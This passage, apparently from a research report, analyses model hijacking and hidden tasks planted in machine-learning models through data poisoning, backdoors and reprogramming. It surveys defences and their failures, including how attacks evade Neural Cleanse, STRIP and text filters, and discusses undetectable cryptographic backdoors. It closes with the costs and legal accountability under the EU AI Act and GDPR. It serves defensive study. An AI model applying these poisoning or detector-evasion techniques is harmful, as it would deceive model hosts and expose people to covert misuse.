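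Whether Ditto counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. It has no added trigger, so it resembles subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker changes the model's answers for a whole group of similar inputs. In NIST's classification, Vassilev and colleagues treat subpopulation poisoning as targeted poisoning, separate from backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, however, count a subpopulation attack that Jagielski and colleagues developed at about the same time as theirs among the few backdoors that need no change to the input. The classifications differ because NIST's requires a trigger pattern, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's accepts any property that the inputs share.

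MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS entries, which also appear in MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, mostly describe the steps an attacker takes, so hidden tasks fit them more easily. In D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* entry, the attacker uses altered data to embed a weakness that is later activated by inputs containing a trigger. According to its *Insert Backdoor Trigger* entry, the trigger lets the attacker produce "their desired effect", which needn't be a wrong label.

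Chameleon matches this pair of entries fairly well. Ditto matches only the poisoning entry, because its attacker adds nothing to the input afterwards. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* lists two possible results of poisoning: a change limited to certain categories or topics, and a general loss of performance. A model that has gained an extra task while staying equally good at its original task doesn't clearly fit either.

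Research surveys have a similar gap. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts attacks by when the attacker implants the backdoor, how the model encodes it, and which task it affects. The affected task is always the victim's own, such as classifying images or detecting objects, so the scheme has no category for a task that belongs to the attacker. The survey does count manipulating inputs at inference, when the finished model is in use, as one way to implant a backdoor, which is close to Cerreta and Costa's usage.

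*BADTV* treats backdoors and hijacking as separate attacks that one file can carry. A task vector can add a skill to a model or, if subtracted, remove one. In one experiment, the same vector planted a backdoor when added and a hidden task when subtracted. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time at most of the poisoning rates tested, and the hidden task was more than 80% accurate. An attacker can evidently do both, so a host has little reason to guard against only one.

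### What the choice of definition changes

Many backdoor detectors look for a small pattern that sends any picture to the same label. A hidden task that reads digits has no such pattern, because its answer depends on the digit. A host who thinks of hidden tasks as backdoors might run one of these detectors and trust a clean result too much. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most existing defences assume fixed trigger patterns. Shi and colleagues deny that their attack is a backdoor, but they tested it against a backdoor detector because nobody had built a detector for hijacking.

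Vassilev and colleagues also cite a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A defender therefore has to decide what counts as a backdoor before looking for one. For example, assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data might help to detect a sticker used as a trigger, but it seems less suited to Ditto, whose "trigger" is an ordinary film review.

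Whether anyone altered the model matters more to a host choosing a defence than whether the attack counts as a backdoor. If someone altered it, the host can trace the data's source, inspect the weights or retrain the model. These measures won't stop HijackFL or adversarial reprogramming, which work on an unaltered model, so the host has to control the queries or return less detailed answers.

Papers on backdoors and on model hijacking both report an "attack success rate", but they use it to measure different things. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet classifier to label any picture containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". It did so 99% of the time, compared with 0% for the clean model, but it only had to learn to notice the pattern. Their face-counting model scored 62% on the harder hidden task of telling people apart.

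The lower figure may well be the greater achievement, though both appear in the same column of their summary of results. The success rate of a fixed-label backdoor should be compared with how often a clean model gives that label, which was already 53% for the Ed Wood reviews. For a hidden task, the more useful baseline is how well the attacker could do the task with a clean model.

A hidden task can also need a measure that makes no sense for a conventional backdoor such as BadNets, whose output on a triggered input is supposed to be wrong. *Two-in-One* checks the quality of the hijacked model's film review translations, which carry the hidden answers, because a bad translation could give the attack away.

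MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* describes a persistent change to the system, made by altering its weights, architecture or the code that runs when it loads. By that standard, reprogramming a classifier is misuse rather than tampering, because it makes no such change.

Data poisoning is less straightforward, because the owner trains the model and there may never have been a clean version. The weights of a Chameleon classifier are what the owner's training produced, so checking the file for later changes will find nothing wrong. The attacker tampered with the data, and the model has changed only in comparison with the one the owner would otherwise have trained.

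The definition of "backdoor" would matter if a seller promised that a model had none. Under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, the promise would cover a hidden digit reader. Under NIST's definition, the seller of a translator hijacked by Ditto could argue that the translator has no trigger and misclassifies nothing. Under Cerreta and Costa's, hardly any seller could honestly make the promise, because almost any model might turn out to have a second use. A buyer worried about hidden tasks would do better to ask the seller to assure them that nobody trained the model, or supplied training data, for an undisclosed task.

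## Can a host detect or remove a hidden task?

A host can examine the model instead of relying on a seller's assurance. The possible checks depend on whether the host can inspect the training data, the weights, or only the queries and answers. Most published tests use tools made to counter backdoors or to remove noise from images.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

If a share q of the pictures in an accuracy test trigger the hidden task, the model's measured accuracy falls by at most q, even if it gets all of them wrong. Ordinary photographs don't contain Chameleon's disguised digits, so q is practically zero for that attack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on sample applications, but random spot checks won't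 reveal how it treats very rare ones.

A drop in accuracy on the original task could alert a host, but it may be too small to notice. Hiding digits in a CIFAR-10 classifier lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point, or 50 of the 10,000 test pictures. Chance alone typically shifts the result of a test that size by about 0.3 points, and the host rarely has a clean copy for comparison. The hijacked face classifier even improved at its original task.

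Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector, searches for a small patch that forces one label. It adjusts a pattern p and a mask w, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, to minimise

‖w‖₁ + L(F(x′), y*), with x′ = (1 − w)·x + w·p.

The first term keeps the patch small, and the second is low when the model F gives the patched picture the suspected label y*. This search suits a backdoor like the nine-pixel pattern that makes an ImageNet classifier output "hen". A hidden digit reader has no fixed label. The search might find a faint pattern that acts like a 3 and produces "cat", but the pattern would probably cover most of the picture, so the detector wouldn't count it as a small patch.

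The face counter that identifies people could be an exception. About 98% of its photographs show none of the four targets, so turning off the trigger pixel should make the model label nearly every photograph "none of them". Neural Cleanse might therefore find that pixel, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the detector only on the "hen" backdoor.

They also showed how to evade Neural Cleanse. During training, the malicious code runs the detector's search and trains the model to label the patched pictures correctly. Neural Cleanse then found a larger patch in the backdoored model than in a clean one. The backdoor still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.9 percentage points. A similar change defeated SentiNet, which looks for picture regions that dominate the model's decision, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

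### Searching the training data

An owner who trains the model can look for poisoned examples beforehand. *Two-in-One* tests this on Ditto with ONION, a filter that measures how much more fluent a sentence becomes when a word is removed. ONION normally deletes the suspicious words, but here the researchers averaged the scores over each translation and flagged translations with a high average. They tried four thresholds on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned translations:

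| Threshold | Poisoned translations caught | Clean translations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Second | 94.9% | 88.6% |
| Third | 84.9% | 72.3% |
| Highest | 77.2% | 51.1% |

The researchers conclude that Ditto can bypass the filter. An owner couldn't use the filter to identify the poisoned translations. At the highest threshold, it would flag about 2.3 million of the roughly 4.5 million clean pairs in the full dataset and about 49,000 of the 63,450 poisoned ones, so only about 2% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

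But an owner who deleted everything flagged might weaken the attack. About 14,500 poisoned pairs would remain. When the researchers planted 15,863 in the full dataset, hidden-task accuracy was 61.35%, compared with 84.63% for the full attack. Accuracy might be somewhat higher after filtering, because the poisoned pairs would make up a larger share of the smaller dataset. The owner would also lose half the clean data, and the researchers didn't measure how much worse that would make the translator.

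The filter did better on summaries, where the highest threshold caught 88.2% of the poisoned text but also flagged 39.7% of the clean text. Deleting single words from the translations worked poorly. At the highest threshold, ONION found only about 29% of the code words, and a third of the words it marked were not code words.

An owner could check pictures by comparing their labels with what they show. About nine in ten of Chameleon's poisoned pictures have a label that contradicts the cover photograph, so the owner could flag every picture whose label differs from a trusted classifier's prediction. A classifier that is 90% accurate would flag about 36,000 of 40,000 poisoned pictures and 5,000 of 50,000 clean ones, if it recognised the covers despite the disguise. This check is untested, and it would fail against Osmosis Distillation if that attack matches its covers to the labels. Searching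 for near-identical covers is also untested.

Shi and colleagues compared the features that the victim's network computes for clean and poisoned distilled images. In a two-dimensional plot of these features, the two groups mixed completely. This is only weak evidence that a detector would fail, because reducing hundreds of numbers to two can hide a real separation.

An owner can also use differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example by capping its effect on the weights and adding random noise. The privacy budget sets how strict the training is, with lower values meaning more noise. Shi and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.5 to 16 against Osmosis Distillation. The lowest budgets stopped the hidden task but also ruined the original one. Both tasks began to recover at a budget of 4 and were almost back to normal at 8.

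The method works best when few examples are poisoned, but every picture in their dataset was poisoned. In a test by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, a related form of training stopped a backdoor planted through 1% of the data and kept the model's accuracy at 66%. It failed against their own code-based attack, which influences every training step and still worked 99% of the time. Ditto poisons about 1.4% of the data, which is close to the 1% in that test, so the method is worth testing against Ditto.

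None of this helps a host who receives a finished model without its data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues also showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that an attacker can edit a finished model's weights to add a backdoor that checks on the training data cannot reveal.

### Scanning a downloaded model

Most scanners for downloaded models look for harmful code in the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares four of them on 41 malicious models, of which they detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93%. The two weakest scanners rely on lists of forbidden functions, which left out several that can open network connections. One repository supposedly contained a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes.

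A hijacked classifier gives no such clues. The paper's own tool, ModelShield, monitors what a model does to the computer when it loads or runs. A classifier does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is recognising a cat or, for the hidden task, a digit, so ModelShield has nothing unusual to detect either.

Zeng and colleagues examined the models' weights. Their detector, built by an AI agent, flagged 91.4% of edited models without needing a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of unedited models. If attackers had edited one in every thousand models on a hub, a scan of a thousand models would raise about 97 false alarms and usually find the edited one. The scan could still help a host choose which models to inspect more closely.

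The detector works because this kind of edit makes large changes to a few neurons. Ordinary training on a hidden task can spread the change over the whole network, so the detector may miss it. Zeng and colleagues also advise hubs to compare each adapted model with its stated original. The comparison wouldn't reveal a hidden task already present in the original, and it can't be done for a classifier trained from scratch.

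### Shrinking or retraining the model

A host who can't find a hidden task can try to damage it by changing the weights. A smaller network has less spare capacity, as the attacks that memorise private pictures showed. In *Model for Peanuts*, an earlier version of the SnatchML paper, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) tested smaller networks as a defence against their attack on clean models. They trained each network at 14 reduced widths and chose the width that best balanced size against performance on the original task.

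In the chest X-ray test, where the hidden task is telling viral from bacterial infections, the chosen networks were a tenth of the normal width:

| Network | Original task, before and after | Hidden task from logits, before and after | Hidden task from features, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 77.6% → 76.4% | 54.4% → 56.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
| ResNet-9 | 85.3% → 85.1% | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
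| MobileNet | 80.1% → 78.0% | 54.4% → 48.2% | 75.1% → 63.3% |

Shrinking ResNet-9 almost stopped an attacker who sees only the logits, with practically no loss on the original task, but it hardly affected an attacker who runs the model and can read its internal features. These results are too uneven for a host to rely on shrinking as a defense. They also come from clean models, so they may not hold for a planted task. An attacker who plants a task trains the network to keep it, so a small network might lose some performance on the original task rather than the hidden one.

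Ghorbel and colleagues also tried what they call meta-unlearning, which trains the network on the original task while pushing it to do badly at a hidden one. The owner has to know which hidden task to guard against. With gender as the original task and ethnicity as the hidden one, accuracy on gender fell from between 85% and 88% to between 65% and 76%, while SnatchML's accuracy on ethnicity stayed around 30%.

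The method left some usable information in the model's outputs, although it seemed to work better against an attacker who trains a small network to interpret them. That attacker's accuracy on the small convolutional network fell from 51% to 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five categories. But SnatchML's simple comparison of logits still reached 27% on the same model, so the attacker's network had failed to use some of the remaining information.

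A host can also try to remove a hidden task by training the model further on clean data. This worked in the federated learning experiments, where the attacker had poisoned only one round, but BadNets' stop-sign backdoor partly survived retraining. The Chameleon and Ditto papers don't test retraining. A host with enough trusted data could train a new model from scratch, but would then have little reason to download one.

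### Filtering queries

Salem and colleagues tried to remove Chameleon's disguise from incoming pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so it tends to lose faint patterns that such photographs don't contain. *CAMH* reports similar tests with an autoencoder and three standard noise filters, using a ResNet34 that recognises traffic signs and has the hidden task of reading house numbers.

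| Attack | Filter | Original task | Hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, digits | None | 89.2% | 99.0% |
| | Autoencoder | about 52% | 11.1% |
| Adverse Chameleon, faces | None | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| | Autoencoder | about 44% | 18.4% |
| CAMH, house numbers | None | 90.82% | 91.82% |
| | Wavelet filter | 87.43% | 91.15% |
| | Median filter | 88.81% | 90.10% |
| | Bilateral filter | 30.62% | 71.17% |
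| | Autoencoder | 35.65% | 69.75% |

The autoencoder stops Chameleon almost completely but lowers accuracy on the owner's task by 37.2 points in the digit test and 41.6 in the face test. Salem and colleagues put the autoencoder in front of a classifier that had not been trained on rebuilt pictures, and a better autoencoder or extra training might reduce this loss.

Against CAMH, the same defence harms the owner's task more than the hidden one. CAMH doesn't disguise its pictures, so house numbers are still recognisable after blurring. The hidden task also has only ten classes, while the owner's has 43, some of which differ only in small details. A filter for CAMH should instead reject pictures that look nothing like traffic signs, but the paper doesn't test this.

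The HijackFL paper tested two defences that examine queries. The attack tries every cloak on the same picture, so in the first defence the host compares the features of all the versions and raises an alarm if exactly one stands out. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this cut the attack's accuracy on digits from 92.75% to 11.64% and on traffic signs from 75.45% to 11.58%.

However, the host must know which queries belong together. An attacker can send the versions on different days, mixed with ordinary pictures. The researchers also assumed the defence wouldn't affect ordinary users, so they didn't measure false alarms.

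Their second defence, feature squeezing, simplifies each picture and rejects it if this changes the model's answer too much. A strict threshold cut HijackFL's accuracy on digits to 12.23%, but it also cut accuracy on the original task from 88.03% to 57.36%. With a looser threshold, accuracy was 86.41% on the original task and 89.34% on the hidden task.

STRIP detects backdoors by blending each query with other pictures and checking how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary trigger, such as a sticker that forces one label, still works after blending, so unusually steady answers suggest a backdoor. Shi and colleagues found that their poisoned pictures produced answers about as varied as clean pictures did. They explain that STRIP misses the faint pattern carrying the hidden picture because blending destroys it.

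That fragility could also help a host. If mild blending or noise disrupts the hidden task before it seriously affects the original one, the host could slightly alter every query without having to identify which ones serve the hidden task. Salem and colleagues expect added noise to harm both tasks, but they give no figures for different amounts.

Limiting queries would slow some attacks much more than others. At 1,000 queries a day, the classifier that memorises private faces would take ten days to leak one face and almost six months to leak all 17. The same limit would let a Chameleon attacker read 1,000 digits a day. These figures are calculated from the number of queries each attack needs, not measured in a test, and an attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

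### Returning less in each answer

A host could also look for hidden queries in the entropy of the model's probabilities,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

which is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure. Salem and colleagues considered rejecting queries with unusual entropy, but found that the values for clean and disguised pictures overlapped. Any threshold would reject many ordinary users. The host would also need examples of the attacker's pictures to choose one.

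A simpler measure is for the host to return only the label, without logits or probabilities. The private layer in *CAMH* needs the logits, and so does SnatchML when the attacker can only send queries. The smile detector that reveals a person's sex needs the probability. The host could still compute these numbers internally.

The papers don't test returning only labels as a defence, and its effect would be limited. Chameleon, the face counter and the calculator need only labels. A CAMH attacker whose hidden task had no more classes than the original could use an ordinary label mapping instead, since plain joint training did almost as well in that case. Users would also lose the model's confidence scores, which may matter to a doctor reading an X-ray.

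Rounding the scores still leaves room for a hidden task's output. A two-class model that reports its probability to the nearest 10% can return eleven different values, which carry up to 3.46 bits, compared with one bit for the label alone. Rounding might not stop the smile detector, whose output depends only on whether the probability is near 50% or far from it.

Ditto puts the hidden answer in the translation itself, so hiding scores wouldn't stop it. A host could have a second, trusted model reword each translation, which should disrupt the attacker's choice of small words. This too is untested, and it would cost more and add some translation errors. SnatchML's other kind of attacker runs the model themselves, so restricting the service wouldn't stop them.

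### Backdoors that nobody can find

These experiments don't rule out that a better detector would succeed. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient detector can exist for some backdoors, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

They consider a classifier with two labels, −1 and +1. A dishonest trainer produces a backdoored classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input x slightly into an input x′ for which

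h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. They proved two versions of this result.

The first applies to any model but assumes that the detector can only send queries. It uses digital signatures, which let someone with a secret key sign a message so that others can check the signature but not forge one. The backdoored model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature hidden in small details. Without the key, finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several backdoored inputs can't make a new one without the key.

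In the second version, the detector has access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proof covers two simple methods: random Fourier features, which passes the input through fixed random functions and trains only what comes after, and a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons. With random Fourier features, telling the doctored random numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For the single-layer network, the proof assumes that a problem related to finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections is hard.

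Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor. But their stronger result doesn't cover the deep networks used in the hijacking experiments, and the backdoor only flips a label.

The argument about signatures should extend to hidden tasks. If a model ran a hidden digit reader only when the picture contained a valid signature, a host without the key couldn't find a picture that triggers it, and the same would be true of any other hidden task. The host might notice the extra machinery in the weights, since this proof covers only queries. The second result doesn't extend as easily, because the weights would have to contain everything needed for a second task.

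The theorem also doesn't show that the attacks tested so far, such as Chameleon and Ditto, are undetectable. Both use data poisoning, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted that way would probably fail their stricter standard, because existing methods can find statistical traces of poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A host may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to introduce a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

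Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of requests. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and makes three requests:

- 20 + 57 = 77
- 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100)
- 77 + 73 = 50 (modulo 100)

The random number cancels out and the result is correct. Each request is random on its own and fails with a probability of 15%, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors very rare. Corrupting the answer to 20 + 30 in particular has little effect, because the program almost never receives that request.

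The 2024 paper applies this idea to models. If the correct labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, the host can work out a clean answer to one query from the model's answers to several random ones. A second method produces a whole clean model when the labels follow certain simpler patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. The host only needs to query the model, and the proofs make no assumptions about what the attacker did. Such a method should remove a hidden task as well as a backdoor, since its result is essentially the same whether or not the original model was clean.

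The method works only if the correct labels have a known structure. Nobody has a formula that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of several unrelated ones, so the method can't yet clean an image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

Randomised smoothing, a more familiar technique that looks similar, adds noise to a query several times and combines the answers. The noisy copies all stay close to the original query, so an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all of them. The 2022 paper found that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the host knows how much the attacker changes the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. The paper also showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

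In another 2024 paper, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treat the problem as a game. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the function that the model should compute, but the input on which the defender must get the right answer is random. The defender can read the weights but has no correctly labelled examples. Defence is possible for only some kinds of function. Neither paper provides a tool that a host could use on deep networks, but both show that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent.

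### Checking where the model came from

Hosts can also examine a model's history. A digital signature on a model file can show who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would reveal tampering on a hub, but not a hidden task that the publisher added deliberately or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose signing a record of the training calculations. Their attack adds a second loss, which requires running extra pictures through the network and so changes the sequence of calculations. An expert checks and signs the correct sequence in advance, and the training software compares every step with it. They built a prototype and know of no efficient way around the check. They assume that the attacker can alter only the code for the loss. The check can't detect poisoned data, because that data goes through the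 normal calculations.

A customer who pays someone else to train a model could ask for mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their hardest-to-detect backdoor changes only those numbers. The customer could supply the numbers or generate them together with the trainer. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof helps only if the customer already knows exactly how to train the model and is just renting computers.

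Records of who supplied each picture would be more useful against poisoning. The owner could check large contributions first and, if a problem appeared later, remove one contributor's pictures and retrain. Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and advise buyers to ask what the seller changed. They warn that popularity is not evidence of safety and that a model can pass an audit and still misbehave.

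## Who pays and who is answerable when a hosted model is hijacked?

If no check catches a hidden task, the host pays to run it and may be held responsible for what it does. Salem and colleagues call these risks parasitic computing and accountability risk, and later hijacking papers repeat both. Parasitic computing is a small risk for most of the attacks tested so far. Accountability risk is harder to assess because it depends on the country, the kind of harm and what the host can prove.

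### Is the computing worth stealing?

The term "parasitic computing" dates from 2001, when researchers at the University of Notre Dame made web servers on three continents work on a logic problem without their owners' knowledge. Messages on the internet carry a checksum, a number that the receiving computer recalculates to see whether the message arrived intact. The researchers turned each possible solution into a message whose checksum came out right only if the solution was correct. Servers discarded the wrong solutions as damaged messages. A server that received a correct one replied that the request was invalid, so the researchers could identify correct solutions by the replies.

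The researchers didn't break into the servers, which processed their messages like any others. They also saved no computing, because sending and receiving a message took hundreds of processor steps and the server did only a few additions in return. They noted that the method would save computing only if the server did more work than it took to send and receive the messages.

The hijacking papers measure the attacker's savings by the price of renting a machine. Salem and colleagues cite Google's European prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model, or about $960 to $21,400 a year. *Two-in-One* cites $0.05 an hour, or about $440 a year, plus $5 for every 1,000 pieces of text. The yearly totals assume the service runs day and night, so an attacker who sends only occasional queries would save much less.

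The attacker also has costs. Let C be the cost of planting the task, p the cost of answering one query with a model of the attacker's own, and d the cost of disguising one query. The attack breaks even after

N = C / (p − d) queries,

and never does if d is as large as p. Suppose a machine rented at $0.11 an hour classifies ten pictures a second, so that p is about 0.0003 cents. If planting the task costs $100 and the disguise is free, the attacker needs about 33 million queries to break even. At 1,000 queries a day, that would take 90 years.

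In the Chameleon attack, the attacker has to run a disguising network for each query, which might take more computing than running a small classifier. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that training this network can take a lot of computing, and suggest adapting an existing one. Reusing it against several victims spreads that computing over more attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that their network needed only 50 rounds of training to work and about 200 to produce the best-looking pictures. But an attacker who has the labelled examples to plant a task could also use them to train an ordinary classifier, and many small classifiers run on a phone.

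The victim can lose much more money when its model is expensive to run. In LLMjacking, attackers use stolen credentials to access hosted models. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) reports that one group of researchers put the worst case at more than $46,000 a day, almost 800 times the daily cost of the most expensive hosting that Salem and colleagues cite. The thieves can also sell the access to others, or lock the company out of its own service by using up its quota. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a growing market for such access. For a criminal who wants free computing, stealing credentials is therefore easier than planting a hidden task, and it gives access to a much more capable model.

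A hidden task is more useful to someone who wants to conceal their involvement or harm the owner. *Two-in-One* describes a hypothetical attacker who makes a translation model rate the toxicity of text and then holds a public competition with it, so that the owner is blamed and also pays for running the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the hidden task needn't work well for this purpose, since one successful demonstration might be enough to accuse the owner.

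### The incident record

Searches of public incident databases turn up no confirmed case of a deployed model with a hidden second task. The closest incidents each differ from model hijacking in an important way.

PoisonGPT (2023) was a tampered language model that imitated a popular open one and gave false answers on a chosen subject. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) describes it as a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. The researchers did publish the model, but it answered questions, as the original did, and had no second task.

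The OECD's AI incident monitor also lists research findings. Its entry *AI Models Can Subliminally Transmit Biases and Unsafe Behaviors During Training* (2026) covers a study in which language models passed on biases and unsafe behaviour through training data that didn't mention them. The study is evidence that training data can carry traits an owner wouldn't find by reading it, but the entry doesn't describe an attack on anyone.

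Criminals have hijacked access to models, as in the LLMjacking cases, and have uploaded model files containing malware. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that attackers had used a company's AI access through a stolen cloud identity. None of these attacks required training a model to do anything new.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. MIT's *Incident view*, which analyses the AI Incident Database, notes that the database relies on submissions, and people can't submit an attack they haven't noticed. If a hidden task works as intended, the model's accuracy score stays normal and the owner receives no complaints. MIT's *Incident overview* classifies about half the reported incidents as intentional and only 2% as having happened before deployment. But the 2% figure may be a poor measure of how common poisoning is, since an attack during training usually becomes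 visible only when someone uses the model.

Another, simpler explanation for the lack of recorded cases is that an attacker could do most of the tasks in the published experiments more cheaply with an ordinary model, so few people would have a reason to plant them.

### A photo sorter with a banned second use

No court has dealt with a hijacked classifier, so the example here is invented. A European firm offers a free online tool that sorts holiday photographs into categories such as beach, mountain and city. It built the tool on a classifier from a model hub. The firm doesn't know that when somebody sends a disguised portrait, the classifier returns "beach" if it classifies the person as gay and "city" if it classifies them as straight.

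This is one of the hidden tasks that worried Salem and colleagues. The classifier might well misjudge many people, but wrong guesses can also do serious harm.

Five parties could be involved, and one person may fill several of these roles:

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | The hidden task and its label mapping | The examples they contributed | Nothing relevant, since they planned the attack |
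| Trainer, if honest | Only the original task | The training data and procedure | Who supplied the data, and whether labels match pictures |
| Model hub | What the publisher declared | Whether the file stays online | The publisher's identity, malware, reports from users |
| Host | The advertised task and perhaps the supplier | Which model to offer, the answers' level of detail, the logs | The model's history and unusual queries |
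| Person sending queries | At least what answers they wanted | The portraits and the use of the answers | Whether the people shown had agreed |

The person who uses the hidden task isn't necessarily the one who poisoned the model. An attacker could sell an app that guesses sexual orientation and send its users' portraits to the firm's hijacked model. The users would know what service they had bought, but not whose computers ran it.

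In both scenarios in *CAMH*, the trainer is the attacker. A company that hired the attacker as a contractor has a contract and knows whom to sue, but a host that downloaded the model from a hub may know the attacker only by a user name.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act has banned biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people by inferring sensitive traits, such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The Act gives a person's face as an example of biometric data (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*). *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example close to the invented case, in which a social network guesses users' sexual orientation from their photographs to show them advertisements. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide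 annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that the European Commission's guidelines treat the conditions of the ban as cumulative, so a system must meet all of them to be covered. The photo sorter's host has a good argument about purpose, because the Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories, and this firm's purpose is to sort holiday pictures. The ban's wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, also refers to putting a system into service "for this specific purpose".

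The attacker did train the model for the banned purpose, but the Act may not clearly apply to them. Publishing the model under a free licence doesn't exempt the attacker, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned ones. However, "placing on the market" means supplying something in the course of a commercial activity, and a lone attacker could deny having one. The Act also bans the use of such systems, but the users it regulates are deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A stranger who sends disguised portraits to somebody else's tool has no obvious authority over it.

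A different test applies to hijacked image generators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and can apply to a provider who never intended such images, if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction mentions data cleaning and output filters as possible safeguards.

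The firm behind a face generator like the one in *Neeko*, which secretly produces other pictures, would therefore have to defend more than its intentions. It could argue that it had no reason to foresee a secret second function. An authority might reply that the attack had been public since 2025 and that the firm never checked its training data. People who merely use such a generator break the new rules only if their purpose is to produce the banned images, and their introduction expressly excludes images produced by accident. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the foreseeability test only to these two bans, so the test doesn't cover the photo sorter.

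The Act also has a cybersecurity rule that seems to fit model hijacking closely. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and names data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks to guard against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that research on robustness aims to limit undesired changes in a model's outputs. A hidden task gives the model a new use but leaves its outputs on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so it is important that Article 15 mentions use as well as outputs.

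The AI Act's cybersecurity rule wouldn't protect anyone in this case, because a tool for sorting holiday photographs isn't high-risk. Even for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, the July amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. High-risk systems that meet the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will then count as meeting the cybersecurity rule.

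A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This exemption leaves another gap, because it would usually cover an image classifier from a model hub, even though the company knows less about that classifier's history than it would if it had bought the classifier.

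### Whose data processing is it?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For the hidden task, the controller is the person who sends the portraits to learn something about the people in them. The firm unknowingly provides the means and doesn't share the purpose. It is still a controller for any processing it decides on itself, such as keeping uploaded pictures for a month.

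Ignorance is a weaker defence for a controller under the GDPR than under the AI Act's ban. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the special rules for sensitive data apply even if a controller wasn't trying to obtain such data, and even if the information is wrong. A firm that counted as controller of the guesses could therefore break these rules without meaning to. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, later that year, the same court ruled that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a firm that was neither at fault nor aware might have to delete data and change its service without being fined.

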